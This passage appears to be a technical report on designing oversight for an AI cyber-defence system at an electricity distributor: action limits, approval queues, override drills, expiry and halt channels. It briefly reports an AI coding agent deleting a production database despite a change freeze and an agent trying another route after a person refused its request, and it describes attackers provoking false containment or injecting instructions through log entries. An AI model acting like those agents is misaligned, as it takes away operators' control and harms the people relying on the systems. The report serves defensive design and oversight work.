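- In $s_0$, advisory, the system proposes actions and a person ratifies them.
- In $s_1$, reversible automated, it acts alone, provided that rollback (returning systems to their earlier condition) fits within a time budget, $\tau_R$.
- In $s_2$, high-impact automated, it takes serious actions that someone authorised beforehand, and a person must review them afterwards.
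- In $s_3$, halt, it is suspended and keeps only minimal authority.

A transition function, $\delta: \Omega \times \mathcal{E} \to \Omega$, takes the current state and an event and gives the next state. $\Omega$ is the set of four states, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of events that can move the system between them, including alarms, human overrides and failed integrity checks on updates. Kang and colleagues also assign each state a probability that a qualified person could override the system in time.

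A specification needs both Ghanem's levels, which apply to actions and stay fixed until someone changes the policy, and these states, which apply to the system and can change within seconds. The frameworks differ most over $s_2$, for which Kang and colleagues give the example of freezing the account that a critical service runs under. Ghanem would allow that at machine speed only if the organisation could tolerate the outage until somebody reversed it. In practice the difference may be small, because Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve high-impact actions on accounts or customer-facing systems.

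### The distributor's envelope

The table below sets out an envelope for the distributor. The time limits are illustrative, and the accountable executive would have to approve them.

| Action | Targets and conditions | Authority | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle a connection | Outside connections to the office network | Acts alone (level 3) | Ends after 30 minutes |
| Block an outside address | Any address not on the list of essential suppliers | Acts alone (level 3) | Ends after 4 hours |
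| Suspend a staff account | Ordinary office accounts | Acts alone (level 3) | Ends after 4 hours |
| Isolate an office computer | Registered office workstations with no approved change under way | Acts alone (level 3) | Ends after 4 hours |
| Isolate the billing server | Restoration tested within the past quarter | Needs approval (level 2), except in the emergency described below | Ends after 1 hour |
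| Suspend an administrator's account | Any except the emergency accounts | Needs approval (level 2) | The approver sets it |
| Make a block permanent | Any address | Needs approval (level 2) | Yearly review |
| Isolate the control-room server, or block a command to a substation switch | None | Advises only (level 1) | Control-room staff decide |
| Revoke every account | None | Not available | The system lacks the permission |

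Throttling comes first because a mistake only slows a legitimate user's connection. Blocking an address does more harm because a supplier might need that connection to repair equipment, so the envelope exempts essential suppliers. Suspending a clerk's account stops one person from working. Microsoft offers a milder alternative that blocks a suspicious account on protected devices but leaves it active in the login service.

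The conditions for isolating office computers resemble those in Microsoft's product, which automatically isolates only workstations, affects only the device involved in the incident and releases it after a set time. The distributor's limit is four hours because its analysts need two hours to review the 60 proposals from an attack. A one-hour limit could release about half the computers before anyone had looked at them, possibly with the intruder still inside.

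More people depend on the billing server, so isolating it normally needs approval. In an emergency, the system may isolate it alone if it finds two independent signs of ransomware and the change calendar shows no approved work on that server. This exception is an extension rule of the kind that Kang and colleagues describe. Another option for important servers is to block only the network functions that the attacker is using, as Microsoft does for machines such as domain controllers, which check logins.

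Suspending an administrator's account can lock out the person who would correct the system's other mistakes. Making a block permanent needs approval because it removes the time limit that kept the harm from an error small. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly allows a cyber-defence agent to contain threats quickly and temporarily but requires an operator to confirm lasting policy changes.

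Isolating the control-room server and blocking a command to a switch both fail the reversibility test. Ghanem gives a similar case as an example of a level 1 task, in which odd behaviour in a control system must be interpreted when an attacker may have influenced the model's baseline for normal behaviour. Revoking every account would lock out the analysts along with the intruder, and no incident at the distributor plausibly requires it.

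Separate software has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from production data and improving rollback. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, a file specifies what each agent may do, and other software validates the agent's output before it takes effect.

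*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a language model that responds to alerts. The model can only choose from a closed list of six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Conventional software then checks the target's format and writes the actual command. This prevents an attacker from passing their own command through the model. But the list includes deleting files, so each action on a closed list still needs to be checked for reversibility.

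### When the envelope lacks context

The condition about approved changes guards against a repeat of the data-migration case, in which the organisation had left the migration out of the time dimension of its envelope. Other routine work can mislead a system. *PocketAgents* notes that traffic from management tools, software updates and antivirus services can look like an intruder's communication with infected machines.

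Kang and colleagues recommend that the system return to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and withdraw the system's authority after repeated false actions against the same class of critical asset. Mass renaming and heavy disk activity are not independent signs, because a single migration can cause both, but a ransom note would be separate evidence.

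In the advisory state, the system needs approval before acting, and an intruder can exploit this by disabling the change calendar or waiting for a migration weekend. The distributor can limit the damage by applying the fallback only to the servers named in the change record and by letting the system still take mild actions, such as throttling, without approval.

Staff can lack context too. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a malicious site. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts mistook these automatic actions for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. An envelope should therefore require the system to label its actions as automatic where analysts will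 see them.

### Provoking the system into a false action

A system without a command to revoke every account can still suspend accounts one at a time until none is left. An attacker who learns the rules of an action envelope can therefore provoke the system into disabling the services it protects, which is the most serious objection to such an envelope.

Enriquez (2026) tested the automatic response in Microsoft's product for *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to CSO Online, Enriquez built a network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder working through many of them. Once the detections reached high confidence, the automatic response disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and left the network's login system inaccessible. The laboratory network was small, and a large company's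 configuration might well behave differently. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but said that customers should keep the feature on and tune or exclude particular groups.

Better detection might not have helped. Microsoft keeps the precision of its containment at 99% or higher, and at 99% about one of the distributor's 120 daily actions would be false. But precision measures each decision separately. In Enriquez's test, each suspension may have been a reasonable response to the activity on that account, and the harm came from the number of accounts suspended.

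An attacker can also target the model's reasoning. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues show in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that manipulated system records can subvert AI agents that manage IT operations. Koutidis and colleagues expect attackers to try to provoke wrong actions, and consider these more harmful in industrial settings, where they might disconnect a sensor or trip a protective relay.

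A filter that screens the model's input caught 189 of 200 hostile messages hidden in log entries, compared with 50 for the model alone. But it offers little protection against an intruder who behaves suspiciously under someone else's account without hiding any instructions.

In a separate live test, Koutidis and colleagues' model proposed 41 actions, all held for human approval. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once it proposed ending a program but named the wrong target. In the stolen-account scenario, it proposed four address blocks and never suggested disabling the account. The format check would have rejected the wrong target, but it would pass a wrong target in the right format, such as a supplier's genuine address. The researchers accept that the choice of action and target remains open to attack.

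### Caps, rate limits and protected assets

If the distributor cannot prevent every provoked action, it can limit how many occur. Koutidis and colleagues restrict the number of actions the system can take per cycle and impose a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes AI agents that operate large networks, adds caps on how many devices one action can affect and how many the system can affect at once.

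A rate limit needs to be combined with a cap on how many computers can be isolated at once. If the distributor allows 20 isolations every ten minutes, each lasting four hours, a patient attacker could provoke 120 an hour and have 480 computers isolated at once, 8% of the total. A cap of 60 would reduce that to 1% and still allow enough isolations to contain the attack in the worked example, even if every proposal were an isolation. However, the rate limit would make that containment take more than 20 minutes, during which the intruder could keep working on the machines not yet isolated.

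The cap should also depend on what the computers do. Losing 60 machines scattered across the company is a nuisance, but losing 60 in the emergency call centre could stop customers from reporting fallen power lines. The distributor therefore needs smaller caps for particular departments and for the security operations centre's own computers.

The system should not be able to act on some assets at all. The distributor would exempt the control-room server and at least two emergency administrator accounts, so that somebody could always log in and reverse the system's actions. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can exempt accounts, devices and network addresses, but warns that exemptions weaken protection. Automatic containment won't stop an intruder who takes over an exempt account, and intruders can identify exempt accounts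 by noticing which ones the system leaves alone. Emergency accounts should therefore stay unused in normal times, and any login to them should alert a person immediately.

If a severe ransomware alert gives the system extra powers, an attacker who can fake the alert can unlock them. The caps and the list of protected assets should therefore still apply during an emergency, and only a person should be able to lift these limits.

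*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* also proposes giving an agent more authority as it proves reliable. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes, but months of good performance are weak evidence of how the system will behave when someone deliberately provokes it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* lists as an open problem how to design boundaries that prevent cascading or irreversible failures.

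The hardest part is deciding what the system should do when it reaches a cap. If it stops acting, an attacker can use up the cap with decoys and then begin the real attack while three analysts work through a queue. If it continues, the cap offers no protection. A partial answer is to switch to milder measures of the kind Kang and colleagues suggest for uncertain cases, such as slowing connections or asking users to prove their identity again. These would hinder a real intruder less than isolation, but the distributor could tolerate applying them to far more computers by mistake.

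## Deciding when a person must approve an action

The distributor's action envelope lets its system isolate an office computer without approval but normally requires an analyst's approval before the system isolates the billing server. Requiring approval helps only if someone can respond before the attack progresses and that person's judgement is better than the system's, both of which an organisation can measure.

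### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the oversight rules for high-risk systems, so for the distributor it matters mainly if the system can cut off equipment that controls the grid. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
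- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Reversing an output only makes sense if the system may already have acted on it. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", which suggests that they don't have to intervene every time.

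Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match, because a wrong one can have serious consequences for the person identified. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Legislators would probably not have written a special rule for biometrics if they had wanted a person to confirm every action of every high-risk system.

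Human oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If wrongly blocking a substation command could injure someone and no other safeguard would prevent the injury, requiring a person to approve the block may be the only adequate measure.

In non-binding guidance, Spain's AI supervisory agency goes further and usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even at high volumes, because supervised automation might do harm that is difficult to reverse (AESIA, 2025). The agency also acknowledges that there are often too many actions to approve each one. Its two worked examples are a doctor validating an insulin dose and an official deciding how much aid a family receives. These involve far fewer decisions in a short time than network defence, where a person might have to make 60 during a ten-minute attack.

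### How fast attackers move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to a second. It is a rough deadline for containing them with little effort. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. These figures cover criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike's own staff observed and exclude those by government spies. In one intrusion, the intruder began moving data out of the network within four minutes of first access.

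*Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports a similar average of 34 minutes, with a fastest case of four minutes, from thousands of incidents that a second security company, ReliaQuest, investigated in 2025. The incidents were at ReliaQuest's customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). Both companies sell automated response and benefit when attacks look fast. Still, the averages from the two sets of investigations are only five minutes apart, so "about half an hour" is a reasonable planning figure for criminal intrusions. The record times are much less useful for planning because each describes a single case.

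Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between first access and the hand-off of that access to a second criminal group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may still be on the first machine, so this figure does not measure breakout time. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

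Many intrusions are slow. Mandiant found that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working under false identities as IT staff. A six-minute review makes little difference when an intruder has been inside for two weeks, but an analyst looking at a new alert often cannot tell whether the intruder is moving slowly or quickly.

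### The approval queue

On an ordinary day, the distributor's analysts could approve every proposed action. The 12 hours of reviewing take up about 17% of the 72 hours that three analysts on duty around the clock provide. A new proposal arrives every 12 minutes on average, so an analyst is nearly always free to review it.

During an attack, however, the two-hour queue lasts about four times as long as the average breakout, which takes 29 minutes. Each analyst can finish four six-minute reviews in that time, so the three of them decide 12 of the 60 proposals and leave 48 undecided. To decide all 60 in that time, the distributor would need 15 analysts, or its three analysts would have to spend at most 87 seconds on each proposal.

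This calculation overstates how many decisions a person has time to make, because the 29 minutes start when the intruder gets in, before the system has detected the intrusion. If detection takes ten minutes, 19 minutes remain, which is enough for nine decisions.

Better tools would help somewhat. Banstola and colleagues estimate that their AI assistant cut the time its most frequent users spent on a ticket by 30% to 50%, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took manually. If the distributor's review time fell by the same proportion, analysts could decide 18 to 27 of the 60 proposals in 29 minutes.

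Grouping related proposals would help more. If 40 proposals stem from one stolen account, an analyst could review and decide them together. But the analyst could then approve 40 mistaken actions with one click, so the system should group proposals only when they rest on the same evidence, and should show how many people the group would affect.

### Measuring whether anyone can intervene

The measure that matters here is override latency, the time from an action being proposed or begun until a qualified person can block or reverse it. Kang and colleagues use it to define an intervention probability:

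$$P_{\text{int}} = \Pr(L \le \tau_O)$$

Here $L$ is the override latency and $\tau_O$ is the time allowed. The intervention probability is the share of cases in which a qualified person can override the system within that time. If the distributor runs 50 drills and somebody succeeds in 40 of them, its estimate is 0.8. The probability can differ between control states, such as advisory and automated, and can change over time.

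With only fifty drills, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.8 is wide, from about 0.67 to 0.89. The average may also hide poor performance on one shift. For example, 30 successes in 30 daytime drills and 10 in 20 night drills would also give 0.8, but the chance of an override at night would be only 0.5.

Kang and colleagues suggest a stricter default for passing an audit, which is that the 95th percentile of override latency must fall within the time allowed. This means the probability of intervention must be at least 0.95, so the distributor would fail with 40 successes and need 48. Organisations can choose another threshold, but should do so before seeing the results.

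The drills also have to resemble an attack. An analyst who gets one simulated alert during a quiet period will probably answer it in time. In the 60-proposal attack, with 29 minutes allowed, analysts decide only 12 of the 60 proposals, so the intervention probability is 0.2. A distributor that tested only single alerts could report a probability of 0.8 in good faith and not discover the lower figure until a real intrusion.

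Kang and colleagues require the person to understand the action as well as override it, so speed alone is not enough. If only speed counted, the distributor could raise its score by telling analysts to click faster.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Researchers studied automation bias long before language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises their distinction between errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that the bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training. He also recalls Bainbridge's observation, made four decades ago, that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get at the work they must take over when it fails.

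Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally could not do the oversight the policies assigned to them. He also concluded that the policies created a false sense of security that helped governments justify using flawed systems.

The closest evidence for security analysts comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 outside analysts 25 emails each to classify as malicious or harmless. One group of 52 worked without the agent. A second, of 56, saw its verdicts and reasons and knew roughly how often it was right. A third saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted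 two errors in each analyst's queue: a malicious email labelled harmless and a harmless one labelled malicious.

| Agent's verdict | What was measured | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "harmless" | Analysts missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Analysts called the harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly "malicious" | Analysts agreed | 88% | 82% |

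Seeing an attack wrongly labelled safe made analysts far more likely to miss it. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant, and analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they were not rubber-stamping these verdicts.

Human approval is a limited safeguard against false actions. Analysts accepted about half of the agent's false alarms, but analysts without the agent did hardly any better on the same emails, so the emails may simply have been hard to judge. Approval also does nothing to catch real attacks that the system dismisses, because the system asks for approval only when it proposes an action.

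### When approval does more good than harm

A reviewer can refuse a justified action as well as stop a false one. Suppose a share $q$ of the system's proposals is wrong, and the reviewer stops a share $s$ of the wrong proposals but also refuses a share $r$ of the right ones. Let $H_f$ be the harm from a false action, $H_m$ the harm from refusing a justified one, and $D$ the average harm from delaying a justified one. Approval then does more good than harm only if

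$$q\,s\,H_f > (1-q)\,(r\,H_m + D)$$

Bono's results suggest that reviewers would stop 46% of false actions ($s$ = 0.46) and refuse 12% of justified ones ($r$ = 0.12). If 15 of the distributor's 120 daily proposals are wrong, the rate in Canale's simulation, reviewers would stop about 7 false actions a day and refuse about 13 justified ones. Leaving delay aside, approval would be worthwhile only if a false action did at least 1.8 times as much harm as refusing a justified one. If just 1% of proposals are wrong, in line with Microsoft's precision target for containment, a false action would have to do about 26 times as much harm.

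These numbers are illustrative. Bono's analysts judged emails, not containment actions, and they did not know the organisation the emails came from. The distributor would have to measure its own reviewers. But the formula shows why a single approval policy is unlikely to suit every action. Wrongly isolating a clerk's computer loses a few hours' work, while leaving an infected one connected might let ransomware spread, so the system should not wait for approval. Wrongly isolating the control-room server could be far worse than leaving an intruder on it for another six minutes.

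### How often people approve AI agents' requests

People who supervise AI coding agents face a similar stream of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

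Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. Testers refused the command in only 13.6% of cases. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing approval with its own product. The testers also weren't security analysts, and they were working on someone else's project with little to lose. The decline over a session is still worrying for the distributor, whose three analysts would receive 60 requests within ten minutes during an attack.

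Participants in another study did much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They took about eight seconds per decision on average.

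The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap between 14% and 60%. Yan's participants saw few requests, often encountered unwanted actions, and read plain descriptions of what would happen. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of technical commands. A defender's approval queue could resemble either experiment, depending on its design.

Cutting the number of requests may not be enough. Another 35 participants in Yan's study first wrote rules for what the assistant could do alone, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who approved everything. (Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison was not fully randomised.)

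A request for approval should also state the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information to judge the action, often because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. An analyst at the distributor should therefore see "disconnects the billing server; 140 staff lose access", not only the server's name and the word "isolate".

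### Making review more than a click

The simplest protection against automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, as Ghanem proposes. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in other kinds of AI-assisted decisions, but it is not yet known whether it works for security analysts during an attack. It also prevents reviewers from saving time by starting from the system's conclusion, so the distributor should reserve it for a few serious actions.

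According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations sometimes increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by attaching a screenshot of each lookup, so that analysts could inspect the evidence behind the report. They concluded that analysts' ability to verify the output mattered most to whether they used it.

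Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes, but only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live operation could lead to a real one. Ghanem wants reviewers to see such errors periodically to stay vigilant. The distributor could follow both recommendations by planting false proposals in a copy of the queue, where approving them has no effect.

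Ordinary records offer an easier way to check whether analysts are reviewing the system's proposals. Ghanem suggests comparing how often analysts override the system with how often it is known to be wrong. If one proposal in eight is wrong and an analyst has approved the last hundred, that analyst is almost certainly not reviewing them.

### The case for mandatory approval

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, June 2025), an essay mostly about tools that attack systems to test them, argues that security AI still needs people for legal and ethical decisions, context, and unusual cases that machines get wrong. One example is XBOW, an AI tool that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them.

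All three arguments apply to the electricity distributor. The company has legal duties to its customers. Someone with authority to speak for the company should decide whether to risk breaching those duties, and a model's accuracy cannot give it that authority.

Staff also know things about the business that logs don't contain. For example, they might know that a storm is coming and repair crews will need the server tonight. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security operations staff at 17 organisations. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as incident analysis, partly because the models lacked organisation-specific knowledge. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit what happened at Banstola and colleagues' university, where the AI repeatedly misjudged tunnels that analysts knew to be harmless.

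People can also look for evidence outside the network. An intruder may control everything the model sees, but an analyst can phone a clerk and ask whether she is travelling. Ghanem adds that people and models probably make different mistakes because they learn in different ways, at least until the person reads the model's verdict and adopts its assumptions. A person asked to approve a series of account suspensions might also notice that the system was about to lock out the whole company, as it did in Enriquez's test.

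### The charge that approval becomes a formality

Critics reply that this argument assumes an attentive expert with time to think, but mandatory approval usually leaves experts tired and working through a queue. Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions to review, checking a sample of automatic actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving every action beforehand. Nobody has tested this prediction directly on security teams. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment supports it, but people who check samples for hours might tire as well.

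An approval step can be worse than none if the person approves actions without reviewing them. It delays justified actions and produces records in which a person appears to have considered every action. Managers may then grant the system powers they would otherwise have withheld, and the approver may later take the blame.

Keeping legal authority with people does not require them to approve every action either. In Ghanem's view, people must decide what the system is for, answer for the results and be able to stop it. An executive who sets limits on what the system may do exercises legal authority over thousands of actions without seeing each one.

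Evidence since June 2025 has weakened the claim that people catch what machines miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the human testers refused only six of them. Adding a review by inattentive people would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The strongest remaining argument for human approval is business knowledge, provided the reviewer has that knowledge and gets time to use it.

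### A rule for which actions should wait

The distributor should make an action wait for approval if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. A mistake would do serious harm that the organisation could not undo within a tolerable time.
2. The reviewer can find out something relevant that the system does not know, such as whether maintenance is under way.
3. In realistic drills, including bursts of proposals, a qualified person decides within the time allowed in at least 95% of cases.

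If a mistake would be minor or quickly reversible, the system should act alone within its set limits, and staff should review its actions later. If a mistake would be serious but nobody can answer in time, an approval step only hides the problem, and the system should not be allowed to take the action at all. If the reviewer would see only what the system sees, the distributor should find an independent source of evidence before relying on approval.

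Isolating the billing server usually meets the conditions. An unplanned shutdown could interrupt payments in ways that reconnecting the server would not repair, and an analyst can call the team that runs it. Suspending an administrator's account meets them too, because the analyst can phone the administrator. Isolating an office computer fails the first condition.

The number of actions awaiting approval at once must also stay small. If each review takes six minutes, three analysts can decide three proposals in six minutes and six in twelve. The distributor can use records of past attacks to count how many proposals would have needed approval at once, then check whether the analysts could have decided them in the time allowed. If not, the distributor needs more reviewers on call or fewer powers that require approval.

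Requiring two people to approve, as Kang and colleagues do for high-impact actions, halves review capacity. If two reviewers performed like Bono's analysts, judged independently and both had to approve an action, they would stop 71% of wrong proposals instead of 46%, but would also refuse 23% of justified ones instead of 12%. A second approver is therefore most useful where a wrong action would be disastrous, and only if that person judges the proposal before hearing the first approver's decision.

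The specification also has to state what happens when nobody answers. If the system acts after ten minutes without an answer, the distributor has supervised automation with a delay, so silence should count as refusal. While the system waits, it can use the same milder measures it uses when it reaches a cap, and analysts can review the most consequential proposals first.

When an analyst refuses an action, the refusal should also cover any other action with the same effect, until the analyst withdraws it or the system presents new evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, one interviewee refused several requests and then watched the agent try another way. An analyst who refuses to isolate the billing server probably wants it to stay available, so the system should not then suspend the account the server runs under.

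## Supervising, stopping and undoing automated actions

The distributor's system isolates office computers, suspends ordinary accounts and blocks outside addresses without human approval. Its analysts cannot prevent every mistake, so they have to notice mistakes early and undo them easily. They can use a short delay for a human veto, automatic expiry, later review, a halt command and rollback. None of these is enough alone, because each depends on something that an attack or a false action can disrupt, such as an analyst's attention, a network connection or a login.

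### A countdown before the action

Finner and colleagues describe a veto delay for OpPic, a demonstration program for steering a vehicle. The software periodically restarts its main component to clear out anything malicious. Before each restart, the user sees a countdown with two buttons, "execute now" and "postpone". The restart goes ahead if the user presses neither. Nobody can postpone it indefinitely.

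With a countdown, the system acts unless someone stops it in time, so a countdown suits only actions that the system could reasonably take alone. If an action needs approval and nobody answers the request, the system should not act.

A countdown gives the intruder extra time. In one case, Microsoft's software isolated a workstation in 128 seconds, spending 102 seconds reaching a decision and 26 carrying it out. A one-minute countdown would have raised the total to 188 seconds. That is short compared with the half hour an average intruder takes to reach a second machine, but long if ransomware is already encrypting files.

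A minute is also too short for a proper review. Each case needs six minutes of an analyst's time, and at the height of an attack the distributor's system acts every ten seconds, so six countdowns would run at once. The delay therefore catches only mistakes that somebody recognises at a glance. Whoever runs the machine is most likely to recognise them, so the billing team and the analysts should both see the countdown. It should not appear on the suspect computer, where the intruder might see it.

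For the distributor, a countdown is probably worth having only before an emergency isolation of the billing server. The system should let staff postpone the isolation once and alert a second person when they do, because an intruder with a stolen staff account could also postpone it.

### Actions that expire

At the distributor, the isolation of an office computer ends after four hours unless an analyst renews it. This limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, or that somebody notices and then forgets.

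Expiry also ends containment that was justified. Microsoft warns that releasing a device or account too early could let the attacker resume. After the attack in the worked example, up to 60 isolations would expire within ten minutes of one another. Three analysts can review them all in two hours, with two hours to spare, but a second attack could use up the spare time. The queue should therefore show how long each isolation has left. If an isolation expires before review, the distributor could restore the computer's internet access but keep it cut off from other office computers until someone reviews it.

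A release can also fail for technical reasons. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* cites a warning in Microsoft's documentation that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company's virtual private network cannot reach the Defender service once isolated. Microsoft offers a script that forces a release, but it works only on Windows versions with certain updates. The distributor should ask its vendor whether the timer runs on the isolated machine, because a timer in the vendor's cloud cannot release a machine that cannot connect to it.

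Orders also need an expiry time. According to trackr.live, if a device is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. An order given on Friday evening could cut off a laptop on Monday morning, after the analysts have closed the case.

Staff also need to know which actions are still in force. Microsoft's main action log lists past actions but not their current status, so the company has added a view, still in preview, that marks each action as active or inactive. Without this view, an analyst who wants to undo a burst of containment actions has to work out from the history which ones are still active.

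### Reviewing actions afterwards

Ghanem makes a later audit of a sample of actions a condition of supervised automation. How much a sample reveals depends on how often the system is wrong. If a share $p$ of its actions is false and analysts check $n$ of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one false action is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the distributor checks 20 of its 120 daily actions. If one action in eight is false, the sample will include at least one false action on 93% of days. If one in a hundred is false, that falls to 18% of days, and even a week's checks have a 76% chance of including one. Sampling quickly reveals frequent mistakes, but it is a poor way to find rare ones, and a rare mistake on an important server may matter most.

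The distributor should therefore review every automatic action on a server and sample those on office computers and accounts. Its analysts have time to review everything on an ordinary day, which would take 12 hours. But a sample of 20 takes two hours, and they could spend some of the other ten on alerts that the system dismissed, because reviewing only the actions the system took will never reveal an attack it missed.

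People who lose access can also provide information if they know whom to call. Windows users see a notice that their computer has been cut off, but according to trackr.live, Mac and Linux users see only that the network has stopped working. The help desk should have the list of active containments so that it doesn't waste time looking for a network fault.

Review afterwards comes too late to help the person already locked out, but it helps the next person if the distributor uses the results to change the envelope.

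### A halt that works without the console

On 29 May 2025 a software flaw took down the online services of SentinelOne, a security software company. SentinelOne (2025) reported that its customers' computers remained protected, but that their security teams could not open the management console. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) adds that teams could not see threats or respond manually, while the products went on blocking activity they classified as malicious. If the console had contained a halt button, the teams would have been unable to use it while the software continued to act.

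Kang and colleagues would require at least two independent channels through which a qualified operator can halt a system. They would also require the halt to reduce the system's authority without opening new routes for an attacker. An emergency account with power over the whole network would fail this condition, because an intruder would gain more from it than from anything the halt protects.

Two channels for halting the system are independent only if no single failure can disable both. A console and a telephone line to the vendor are not independent if the vendor needs the same cloud service as the console to carry out the request. Kang and colleagues ask for a map of such dependencies as part of the evidence. Enriquez warns that an attacker can also trigger automatic containment that disables a company's own access. A halt command that needs an ordinary login could then fail too.

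Ghanem wants the halt to work outside the AI models, because an attacker who has corrupted a model has also compromised every check that relies on it. A simple watchdog program with fixed rules could trigger the halt, for example if the system tries to act on a protected asset. A person would still have to choose those rules and be accountable for them.

The distributor's first channel could be the console. The second could be a switch on a separate management network that cuts the system's command path to the company's computers. Operating the switch would require credentials kept outside the normal login service. The software installed on each computer may still be able to isolate the machine without instructions. The distributor could let it do so only while it holds a short-lived permission from the centre, renewed every few minutes. However, an intruder could then suspend automatic isolation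 by cutting the connection, so ordinary malware blocking should not depend on the permission.

A halt must cancel orders that the system has issued but not yet carried out, including any waiting for an offline laptop to reconnect. It does not undo containment already in force. Any analyst on shift, including the managed security firm's analyst at night, should be able to halt the system, but restarting it should take two people. An unnecessary halt can usually be corrected quickly, and analysts who fear blame for one may wait too long to stop the system.

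### What must keep running

An intruder who can persuade the staff to halt the system has disabled part of the defence. In ordinary machinery, stopping is often the safe choice, but a halted security system leaves the network exposed to whatever it was fighting. Kang and colleagues' halt state accordingly leaves the system minimal authority rather than switching everything off. The distributor needs to specify that minimum protective state in advance:

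- Firewalls and antivirus software keep enforcing the last approved rules.
- Detection, logging and alerts continue, and analysts can contain threats by hand.
- Containment already in force continues until it expires, with timers that do not depend on the halted software.
- The emergency accounts and the control room's view of the grid remain available.

The model stops choosing new containment actions and changing its own settings. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) says a supervisor must be able to select a similar "monitor and log only" setting instantly. It also proposes letting the supervisor reset the software to an approved configuration.

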